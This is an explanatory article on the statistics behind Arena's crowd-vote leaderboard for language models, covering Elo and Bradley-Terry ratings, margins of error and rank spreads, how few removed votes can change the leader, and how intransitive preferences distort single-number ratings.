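# Hidden assumptions in Elo-style rankings of language models from crowd votes

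## How do crowd votes become a rating?

Crowd-vote leaderboards rank language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by the preferences of ordinary users. The best-known is Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each comparison is called a battle. Arena uses millions of battles to compute a rating for every model, then ranks the models by rating. *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 paper by the platform's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, explains the statistics behind the leaderboard. By then, leading developers were already citing the leaderboard widely.

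Arena went online on April 24, 2023, as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, run by the research group LMSYS. The first leaderboard covered one week, nine models and about 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B in first place with a rating of 1,169 (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). In September 2024 the project left LMSYS and moved to its own site (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 it became a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., trading as LMArena (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). It was renamed Arena in January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users. It earns money partly by selling evaluations to the labs whose models it ranks.

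On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models on the strength of 9,241,799 votes. These were the first ten:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 |
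| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1,501 |

The word in brackets is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Vicuna-13B, the first leader, now ranks 393rd.

A week earlier, the top 27 models were within 44 points of each other, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary by a Chinese technology site. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 on 4,273 votes, Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522, and Claude Opus 4.8, in 27th place, had 1,482. Arena gives every model a unique rank, however small the gap, and shows beside it the range of ranks that statistical uncertainty allows. Whether a gap of 4 or 44 points is large depends on how Arena converts votes into ratings.

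### From prompt to vote

In each Arena battle, a user writes a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it and shows their answers side by side without names. Arena supplies no prompts because Chiang and colleagues wanted varied ones that resemble real use. The user can vote for either answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models before deciding. Users don't score answers on a scale, since that would require a common grading standard, which would be hard to set for thousands of strangers.

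The names appear only after the vote. Arena also lets people compare two models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes do not count toward the leaderboard. Anonymity can also fail when a model mentions its own name or its maker in an answer, so Arena filters out those conversations.

Since a redesign in May 2025, users have been able to continue a conversation after voting. Arena draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model instead receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen. LMArena (2025) found that about 70% of votes in data from spring and summer 2025 were the first in their conversation. In the remaining 30%, people judged how well a model continued from text that another model may have written. All 118 votes from one conversation were counted.

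Arena also collects votes from visitors who use the site to chat with one model. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of those sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. These votes have counted since May 12, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Their prompts are longer and harder on average, and more of them involve coding.

### The Elo system, and why order matters

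Arena first turned votes into ratings with the Elo system, which comes from chess. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B. Count a win as a score of 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. Before the vote, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the vote, with S_A as the score A actually got, A's rating becomes

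new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

and B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. Arena's early code used K = 4, as the version reproduced by bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, shows.

If A is rated 1,200 and B is rated 1,100, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.562, so A's expected score is 1/1.562 = 0.64. If A wins, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.44 points, which makes the ratings 1,201.44 and 1,098.56. If B wins, A loses 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 points, a larger change because B's win was less expected.

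Each update starts from the ratings left by the previous one, so the same results can produce different ratings if they arrive in a different order. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 and play twenty battles, winning ten each. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, B finishes about 4 points ahead. If the order is reversed, A finishes about 4 points ahead. The order of battles alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between first and second place in mid-November 2026.

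Chess federations accept this because players improve and decline, and recent games are better evidence of current form. K sets how quickly older results lose influence. With K = 4 and evenly matched opponents whose ratings hold steady, a result loses half its influence after about 120 further battles. The rating of a model with 20,000 votes would depend mostly on the last few hundred. Chance alone would make that rating fluctuate with a standard deviation of nearly 19 points, even if the model never changed. A smaller K would reduce these fluctuations, but a new model would take longer to reach its proper rating.

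LMSYS ran into exactly this. It tried to tune K, found no setting that was both stable and quick, and fell back on shuffling the battles 1,000 times and combining the ratings from all the different orders. In December 2023 it dropped the workaround and changed the method, for reasons it gave in a second post with the same main title, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Chess needs a rule that players around the world can apply game by game, but Arena holds the complete record of its battles in one place and can compute everything at once. And most language models, unlike chess players, stay the same after release. (LMSYS did add that companies can change a model behind its public name without notice, and it began to list dated versions separately where it could.)

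### The Bradley-Terry model

The replacement is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor one fixed strength, written β here, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same S-shaped curve as the Elo system, in different units, but estimates the ratings differently. Elo updates ratings after each battle, while the Bradley-Terry fit looks for the set of strengths that makes the entire record of votes most probable, so the order of the battles doesn't affect the result.

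To find those strengths, write y_t = 1 if the first model won battle t and y_t = 0 if it lost, and let p_t be the probability of a win that the formula gives for that battle. The logarithm of the probability of the whole record is then

log L(β) = Σ_t ( y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t) )

and the best-fitting strengths are those that make this sum as large as possible. Each vote adds one term, and a vote that the strengths made unlikely costs a lot.

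In practice this is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of columns. Each battle is a row and each model is a column. The row has +1 in the first model's column, −1 in the second model's column and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is who won, and the fitted coefficients are the models' strengths. Arena can also add columns for other influences on the vote. When it began to count votes from converted chat sessions, it found that people in those sessions favored the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model earlier in the conversation. It gave each effect its own column to keep the bias out of the models' ratings.

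For any one battle, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to A's strength is A's actual score minus its expected score. At the best fit, each model's slopes add up to zero, so its expected wins over all its battles equal its actual wins. An Elo update is a step along the slope for a single battle, so online ratings keep changing as long as votes arrive. Arena describes this as both a benefit and a drawback, because the ratings can adapt as the world changes but never converge.

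The Bradley-Terry model can estimate how two language models compare even if voters have never compared them directly. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 battles. The odds are 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to 1, and the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.78, about 0.58. Now suppose B also beats C in 64 of 100 battles, and A has never faced C. The odds multiply along the chain, so A should beat C with odds of about 3.2 to 1, or 76% of the time. Arena depends on this kind of inference because its 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs. Even if the 9.2 million votes were spread evenly, each pair would have only about 100, and many old models left the site before their later rivals existed.

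### What the points mean

Strengths such as 0.58 look nothing like the numbers on the leaderboard, so Arena rescales them. It uses the chess convention, in which 400 points stand for odds of ten to one:

rating = constant + (400 / ln 10) × β ≈ constant + 173.7 × β

The difference of 0.58 between A and B becomes 100 points. (Arena describes multiplying the coefficients by 400, which is right if they are base-ten logarithms.)

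The constant is arbitrary because adding the same amount to every strength leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so only differences between ratings on the same leaderboard are meaningful. In its 2025 analysis, Arena set the constant by fixing the rating of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. An example in LMArena's released ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, used votes from 2025 without that anchor, and the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was rated 1,124. Vicuna-13B was rated higher, at 1,169, on the first leaderboard of 2023, but that doesn't mean it was the better model.

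Differences translate into win rates as follows:

| Gap in points | Odds for the higher-rated model | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 to 1 | 50.6% |
| 44 | 1.29 to 1 | 56% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The first two rows show the gaps from mid-November 2026. If the ratings were exactly right, voters would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to the runner-up in 506 of 1,000 battles, and to the model in 27th place in 563 of 1,000. A difference of 26 places looks much larger than that. Each rating also has a margin of error, which was 10 points either way for Gemini 4 Carbon.

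"Win rate" here includes ties. The formula allows only two outcomes, so LMSYS decided in 2023 to count a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. Its code treated "both bad" votes the same way. If 30% of the battles between two models are counted as ties, a win rate of 56% means the stronger model wins outright 41% of the time and loses 29%.

Under this rule, a vote that both answers were excellent has the same effect as a vote that both were useless, pulling the two ratings toward each other. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaging of votes that Arena released in 2025, instead counts a tie as one half and "both bad" as zero. For votes from converted chat sessions, Arena uses only clear choices of one answer over the other, so it needs no rule for ties. The half-and-half rule has critics, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

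### Which models meet, and how much each vote weighs

LMSYS has changed how Arena pairs models. In the first week it paired models that it expected to be close in strength, then switched to giving every pair the same chance to cover all the models. By 2024 it was again favoring evenly matched pairs, where the winner was harder to predict.

Chiang and colleagues turned this into a rule that shows each pair of models in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so early votes reduce it far more than late ones. If two pairs have equally variable results, one with 100 votes would be shown about 30 times as often as one with 1,000. To test the rule, they estimated model strengths from 213,576 past votes and used them to simulate new battles. The rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win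 rates of individual pairs to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. For the ratings, the difference was much smaller, 16,400 votes against 17,200.

The current policy is looser. In Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model typically has the same chance of selection, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The version of April 30, 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), specified that new and leading models may appear more often. The motive is partly commercial, since people come back to a site that gives them good answers. Arena had given much the same reason in its reply to critics, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must have two. The rest can include unreleased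 models under code names. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

Uneven pairing would distort a simple table of win percentages, because a model that met mostly weak opponents would look strong. The Bradley-Terry fit already accounts for opponents' strength. Arena corrects for the subtler effects that remain by inverse-probability weighting, which weights each vote in proportion to one divided by the probability that its pair was shown. Suppose the site shows A against B in 60% of battles, and A against C and B against C in 20% each. A vote on A and B then gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and a vote on either other pair gets 1/0.2, or 5. Over 1,000 battles, each pair ends up with the same total weight.

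If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, the ratings would settle at the same values in the long run with or without these weights, because the same strengths would explain the results for every pair. The weights matter when the model is only roughly true. In the earlier chain, A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, so the model predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. If A wins only 60% of their battles, no set of three strengths can reproduce all three results. With equal weight on each pair, the best fit puts A about 114 points above C. If A and C hardly ever met and nobody reweighted the votes, the gap would stay close to 200. The rating therefore depends on which pairs dominate the data. The weighting counts every pair equally, so that the balance doesn't depend on which pairs Arena was showing people that month.

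Arena promises in its policy that its scores "remain unbiased" whatever sampling probabilities it sets, because it reweights the votes. This is fair as a claim about how pairs are chosen, but reweighting doesn't account for who voted or what they asked. It can help with uneven data, but it can't supply results for two models that were never compared, or the information missing for a model with few comparisons. It also magnifies the noise in rare pairings, where a few votes stand in for many. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers tested several rating systems on Arena's votes and one other dataset, and found Bradley-Terry ratings accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a relative of the Elo system, was more consistent when the numbers were uneven.

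### What has to be true

The regression will return a rating for any table of votes, whatever lies behind them. Most people read a higher rating as a sign that users like themselves would find the model's answers better, by roughly the margin in the table of win rates. For that reading to be right, all of the following must hold:

1. Each model has one fixed strength, whatever the prompt and whoever the voter.
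2. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths.
3. The votes are independent, so that one vote does not influence another and no person or conversation counts as many separate witnesses.
4. The prompt mix and the voters match the uses and the people that the reader has in mind.
5. Models, voters and prompts do not change while the votes come in.
6. Nobody chooses which models to enter or which scores to publish after seeing how the votes turned out.
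7. People vote sincerely, and they vote for the better answer, not for something that merely looks like quality.

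## How certain is a model's place in the ranking?

Even if all seven conditions held, two equally strong models would rarely get equal ratings. Arena's ratings are based on only a sample of the battles people might have run, and in almost any sample one model will do slightly better than the other by chance. The size of this sampling error depends mainly on the number of votes.

### From votes to a margin of error

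Suppose a model wins a share p of n independent battles. The standard error is the typical distance between this win rate and the one that endless voting would produce:

SE(p) = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that wins half of 3,000 battles, this is √(0.25/3,000) = 0.0091, or 0.91 percentage points. Near an even win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 6 points. In general,

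SE(rating) ≈ 173.7 / √( n p(1 − p) ) ≈ 347 / √n

where the last form holds for evenly matched opponents. Both forms assume that the opponents' own ratings are already well measured.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimated rating, which is 12 points for 3,000 votes. If Arena repeatedly collected a new set of votes and computed an interval from each set, about 95% of those intervals would contain the rating that unlimited votes would give.

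The formula comes close to the margins that Arena published in mid-November 2026. For Gemini 4 Carbon, with 4,273 votes, it gives 10.4 points, and Arena gave 10. For Gemini 4 Argon, with 20,779 votes, it gives 4.7, and Arena gave 5. For the models with the most votes, the formula's margins are too small. It gives less than 2 points for a Google model with 132,181 votes, but Arena gave 3, probably because the opponents' ratings also have errors.

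### From margins to ranks

Arena uses these intervals to calculate each model's range of possible ranks, called the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lower bound is above its upper bound. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper bound is above its lower bound. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

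In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval ran from 1,516 to 1,536. Only two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, had intervals that reached above 1,516, so Carbon's spread of possible ranks was 1 to 3. Three models could have been first, and 20 could have been in the top ten. The model in 24th place, with just under 4,000 votes, had a spread of 9 to 50.

To compare two models, it's better to look at the gap between their ratings. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Carbon led Argon by 4 points, with a margin of √(10² + 5²), or about 11. For someone with no prior view, the chance that Carbon is really ahead is roughly three in four. Establishing a 4-point lead at the 95% level would take about 58,000 votes for each model.

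Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a stricter test than checking the difference between their scores directly. Argon's interval and Muse Wonder's touched at 1,517, so Muse Wonder's rank spread included first place. But the gap between their scores was 11 points with a margin of about 8, so a direct test would put Argon ahead. On the other hand, a 95% interval misses the true score one time in twenty, so on a leaderboard of 427 models about 21 intervals should be wrong by chance.

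A model at the very top of the ranking warrants extra caution if it has few votes. Ratings based on few votes swing the most, so these models are the most likely to land in first place through luck. (This is also why a developer can gain by entering several versions of a model and publishing the best.) The problem is worst on Arena's smaller leaderboards, which use only part of the votes. In one narrower category, Arena listed at least eight models that could have been first. On the French leaderboard of December 2025, every model in the top ten could have been first. Arena put a Baidu model in first place there on 179 votes, with a margin of error of 47 points and a rank spread of 1 to 38.

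### What the margin leaves out

LMArena used to compute its intervals with the bootstrap. This method draws votes at random from the record, allowing repeats, until it has a new dataset of the same size, and then refits the ratings. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of each model's ratings as that model's interval. LMArena's current code uses a direct formula instead, which is faster. In their usual form, both methods treat each vote as a separate piece of evidence.

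Votes from one person are not fully separate. Arena lets people vote as often as they like, and someone who likes long answers will probably like them every time. If each voter casts m of a model's votes, and any two of those votes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If, for illustration, each person casts five votes and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and a margin of 10 points should be 13. Random pairing reduces this problem because a person who votes ten times will seldom see the same model twice, but one person's taste for long answers still helps every model that writes them. Similar prompts can cause the same problem, since a hundred near-copies of one riddle provide less information about a model than a hundred different questions.

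Nobody outside Arena can measure the effect of repeat voters in the main public datasets. The widely used set of 57,477 votes and the 2025 release of about 140,000 votes both lack voter identifiers, although the 2025 release marks votes from the same conversation. Arena can tell voters apart to some degree, and in September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns.

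The intervals also leave out any error in the Bradley-Terry model or in the votes. If something pushes a model's rating 20 points too high, it will do so in every resample, and the interval will be narrow but in the wrong place. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, measured such an error. They had eight AI models judge answers from Arena battles and compared the resulting ratings of 55 models with ratings from human votes. The judges mostly put the models in the right order, but their ratings were off by 28 to 63 points on average, too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. Human voters may not share this bias, but resampling their votes wouldn't reveal a consistent error either.

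### How few votes decide first place?

A confidence interval describes what might happen with a different random sample of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, instead searched Arena's existing votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a shortcut from statistics. After fitting the ratings once, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. A vote matters more if its result was surprising, and if the models in it have few other votes. They removed the votes that contributed most to the gap, refitted all the ratings and checked whether the order had changed. They started with the closest pair and stopped at the first reversal. The search can miss a small set of votes that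 would reverse a pair, but every reversal they reported comes from a full refit. For about 50,000 votes, the search took under three minutes on a laptop.

Removing two of the 57,477 votes in the Arena set was enough to change which model ranked first. Two preview versions of GPT-4 held the top two places, and the removed votes were the second-placed version's loss to Vicuna-13B and its loss to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both far weaker models. In one battle the user had asked how to package Python classes, and in the other the user had asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's answer in both cases.

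The researchers repeated the search on other leaderboards and on two sports. Arena's older rule let models share a rank when their intervals overlapped, so the researchers also counted how many votes they would have to remove to change which models tied for first place.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group in joint first place |
|---|---|---|---|
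| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Arena, text, judged by AI | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Arena, images as input | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Arena, search | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.1%) |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | – |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 (2.2%) | – |

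MT-bench is a set of 80 prepared questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and careful questions made its ranking more robust. They may be right, but MT-bench also compared only six models, so there were fewer pairs that could be nearly tied. The basketball ranking was almost as fragile as Arena's, even though it involves no prompts or voters.

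The percentages look more alarming than they should, because most votes on a leaderboard don't involve either of the top two models. As a rough estimate, when opponents are evenly matched, removing one of a model's wins lowers its rating by about 347/n points, where n is the number of votes it has received. Closing a gap of d points therefore means removing wins equal to about d/347 of the model's votes. For Gemini 4 Carbon's 4-point lead in mid-November, that is about 50 of its 4,273 votes, which is 1.2% of its votes but only about 0.0005% of all votes on the leaderboard.

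This share doesn't depend on the number of votes, whereas sampling error shrinks as votes are added. With a million votes for each model, the margin of error for the gap would be about 1 point, so a 4-point lead would be statistically beyond reasonable doubt. Removing the right 1.2% of one model's votes would still erase that lead.

Losing votes at random affects the ranking far less. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena text votes, about 575 votes, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader kept its place in every trial. This is reassuring if the only concern is luck, but less so if the decisive votes might have something in common, such as coming from one careless voter or involving one odd type of prompt.

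### Dropping, adding and flipping votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extended the method to added and reversed votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026). Reversing a vote is equivalent to removing it and adding its opposite, so it should have about twice the effect of a removal. On the same 57,477 votes, they changed the leader with three reversals, five removals or nine additions, whereas Huang and colleagues had needed only two removals. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set, so each number is an upper limit on the fewest changes needed.

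Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a harder target, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped. At the boundary they tested in the Arena data, between 22nd and 23rd place, removing two votes was enough to swap the models, but meeting the harder target took 19 removals. Across their seven datasets, the harder target took about 13 times as many changes on average, and on some datasets they couldn't reach it even by changing 5% of the votes. Relying on intervals instead of single ranks therefore gives readers real protection, though 19 votes is still a small number in Arena's data.

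The order as a whole held up much better. The study measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and falls as more pairs of models change places. Thirty reversals, chosen to do the most damage, lowered τ to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among 64 models changed order. The study treats this as evidence of fragility, but it could equally reassure someone who only wants to tell strong models from weak ones.

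Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. Deleting every battle involving the most influential model, about 6% of the data, changed the ranks of 28 others, one of them by ten places. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which other models it has been compared with. Deliberate vote rigging changes ranks through the same calculation, but an attacker also has to find the right battles and get past Arena's defenses.

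### Does the choice of algorithm change the order?

All these tests changed the votes but kept the Bradley-Terry model. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Michigan Engineering's advice on leaderboards, instead compared four algorithms on the same votes. Two were the Elo system and the Bradley-Terry model. The third, Glicko, resembles the Elo system but also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and moves uncertain ratings further after a result. The fourth, a Markov chain, is based on imaginary walkers who move between language models, usually toward the winner of a battle. The models where they spend the most time rank highest.

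One dataset contained 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 battles per model. The other, called SLAM, came from a controlled test of 11 models with just over 500 comparisons each. On the SLAM data, the four algorithms nearly agreed, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99 (1 means the same order). On the Arena data, the correlations fell as low as 0.74. The correlation between Elo and Bradley-Terry was still high, at 0.94, but between Bradley-Terry and Glicko it was only 0.81.

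No algorithm won every test. The first test used sets of three models in which voters usually preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and measured how often the final ranking kept that order. In the Arena data, Bradley-Terry kept it for 77% of the sets, Elo for 68%, Glicko for 57% and the Markov chain for 51%. The second test fitted each algorithm to three quarters of the battles and scored its predictions for the rest from 0 to 1. Elo scored 0.90, Glicko 0.88, Bradley-Terry 0.82 and the Markov chain 0.77. On the SLAM data, all four scored 0.87 or 0.88.

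Bradley-Terry's low score is somewhat suspect. As Daynauth and colleagues explain in their 2024 preprint, the score compares the number of wins an algorithm predicts with the actual number, and doesn't check individual votes. Bradley-Terry's predicted wins match the actual wins for every model in the data it was fitted to, so it should score well. Yet it did badly on GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Daynauth and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of logistic regression with rare events, but nearly 4,000 losses are not rare. The treatment of ties, or the way the score averages over pairs, might explain the result just as well.

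Their case against Elo is stronger, even though Elo scored best at prediction. Its results varied with the constant K and with the order of the battles, and the order problem had already led LMSYS to drop Elo. In one test on the SLAM data, they averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 random battle orders, and when they repeated the process, two models swapped places. They recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven numbers of battles, such as Arena's, and Bradley-Terry for most others.

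Smaller choices, such as whether to count ties, can matter too. Arena also publishes a version of its text leaderboard that leaves ties out. In November 2026, excluding ties raised Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to 1,550 and widened the gap between first and tenth place from 29 points to 36. The first eight models stayed in order, while an Anthropic model rose from 11th to ninth. The algorithm and its settings change the order mostly where models have similar ratings or very different numbers of battles. Both are common at the top of the leaderboard, because new models enter there with few votes.

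### Are the top models simply equal?

Perhaps none of this is a fault in the ranking. If the best models are nearly equal, no method could order them reliably, and it is unsurprising that two votes can swap them.

Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the leader's closest rivals from the data. After they removed all the runner-up's battles, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes instead of two. After they removed the second to fifth models, it required dropping 63. So first place was fragile mostly because the top models were nearly equal. Sixty-three votes are still only 0.1% of the dataset, but they equal about 3.5% of the battles of an average model in it.

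This explanation doesn't make the ranks more informative, however. If two models are nearly equal, readers learn almost nothing from which is first and which is second, and first place is a weak basis for a celebratory press release. The same is true of lower ranks. Removing a single vote swapped the models in 10th and 11th place, and removing another swapped those in 20th and 21st.

The order of two models is much more certain when the gap between them is wide. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon was 44 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in 27th place, about four times the margin of error for that gap. Erasing the gap would require removing roughly 540 of Carbon's 4,273 votes.

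## Can one number per model describe the votes?

Ratings can be far apart and still describe the votes poorly. The Bradley-Terry model predicts every win rate from one strength per language model, so it can't account for a model that does unusually well against one particular rival. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, explains that assuming a single strength also lets Arena rank models that have never been compared directly.

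### What a single strength implies

Call p_AB the probability that a vote favors A over B, with ties split equally, so that p_BA = 1 − p_AB. Weak stochastic transitivity means that majorities line up in an order:

if p_AB ≥ ½ and p_BC ≥ ½, then p_AC ≥ ½

Strong stochastic transitivity also constrains the size of the majority:

if p_AB ≥ ½ and p_BC ≥ ½, then p_AC ≥ max(p_AB, p_BC)

If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the weak form requires A to beat C at least half the time. A moderate form requires at least 60%, the smaller of the two win rates, and the strong form requires at least 70%, the larger. Any set of win rates that satisfies the strong form also satisfies the other two.

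The Bradley-Terry model implies all of them. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then β_A − β_B and β_B − β_C are both zero or more. Their sum is β_A − β_C, which is therefore at least as large as either. A larger difference means a higher win rate, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C.

In fact the model demands more than strong transitivity, because it fixes the third win rate exactly. In the earlier chain of two 64% win rates, a 70% win rate for A over C would satisfy the strong form, but Bradley-Terry predicts 76%. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general condition. Take the logarithm of the odds for each pair and add these up around a loop of models:

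ln(p_AB / p_BA) + ln(p_BC / p_CB) + ln(p_CA / p_AC) = 0

One strength per model can reproduce all the win rates if and only if this sum is zero for every loop, including longer ones.

Describing real votes with one number per model requires a strong assumption. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that n language models have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win rates, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free strengths to fit them. For Arena's 427 models, 426 numbers must account for 90,951 win rates.

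### How consistent voters produce a cycle

Even weak transitivity can fail when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two thirds of voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

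Differences between prompts can also produce a cycle, even when all voters agree. Everyone might rank three models A > B > C for coding, B > C > A for fiction and C > A > B for factual questions. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the combined votes form a cycle, although the votes within each category don't.

Such cycles can arise without a contrived electorate. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people each rank three answers in a random order, the probability of a cycle stays above a fixed positive value however many people vote. For large groups, it is close to 9%. Real voters agree with each other more than random ones do, which makes cycles rarer when one model is clearly better, but the top models on Arena are not clearly separated.

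Suppose the votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. (This happens if four fifths of voters divide equally among the three orders above and the rest divide equally among the reverse orders.) If each pair has the same number of votes, every model wins half its battles and all three ratings are equal. The ratings then predict an even split for every pair, and each prediction is wrong by 10 percentage points.

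The ratings are misleading in a different way when some pairs have more votes than others. Suppose there are 900 votes on A and B, 900 on B and C, and only 100 on C and A. The unweighted fit puts A about 51 points above B, and B about 51 points above C. Because the two larger pairs have more influence on the fit, it predicts that A beats C about 64% of the time, when in fact C beats A 60% of the time.

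Arena's inverse-probability weighting removes this effect. A vote on C and A now counts nine times as much as a vote on either other pair, and the ratings are equal again. The cycle remains, and the ratings still predict none of the three results correctly. The weighted ratings also depend heavily on a small number of votes. If C had won 55 of its 100 battles against A instead of 60, as could easily happen by chance, the weighted fit would put A 12 points above B and B 12 above C. In the unweighted fit, the same five votes would change each gap by only about 3 points.

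### When the top-rated model loses to the runner-up

A single number can also mislead when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time, again with equal votes on each pair. A has a majority against both B and C, and B has a majority against C, so weak transitivity holds. Strong transitivity fails because it requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time.

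The Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, 26 points above A and 102 points above C. It predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, but B wins only 48%. Removing C from the leaderboard leaves only the votes between A and B, which have not changed, and puts A in first place by 14 points.

The average win rates explain the order:

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Rating, with C at 0 |
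|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52% | 55% | 53.5% | 76 |
| B | 48% | – | 70% | 59% | 102 |
| C | 45% | 30% | – | 37.5% | 0 |

Ranking by average win rate is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often, on average, voters prefer it to each of the others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that if data is unlimited and every pair is equally likely to appear, the Bradley-Terry fit always orders the alternatives by their Borda count. They were studying how companies train chatbots on human feedback, but the theorem also applies to leaderboards.

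This is because, as described earlier, the fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. A model with a higher rating has a higher expected win rate against every opponent, and so a higher expected average. Since the expected and actual averages match, ranking the models by rating gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. This holds whether or not the votes contain cycles, and whatever the reasons for people's preferences.

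Arena's weighting brings its fit closer to these conditions, but many pairs of its models have no votes to weight. Its rating is therefore best read as a summary of how a model does against the model pool. How badly model C loses to model B affects the order of A and B, even though it matters little to someone choosing between those two.

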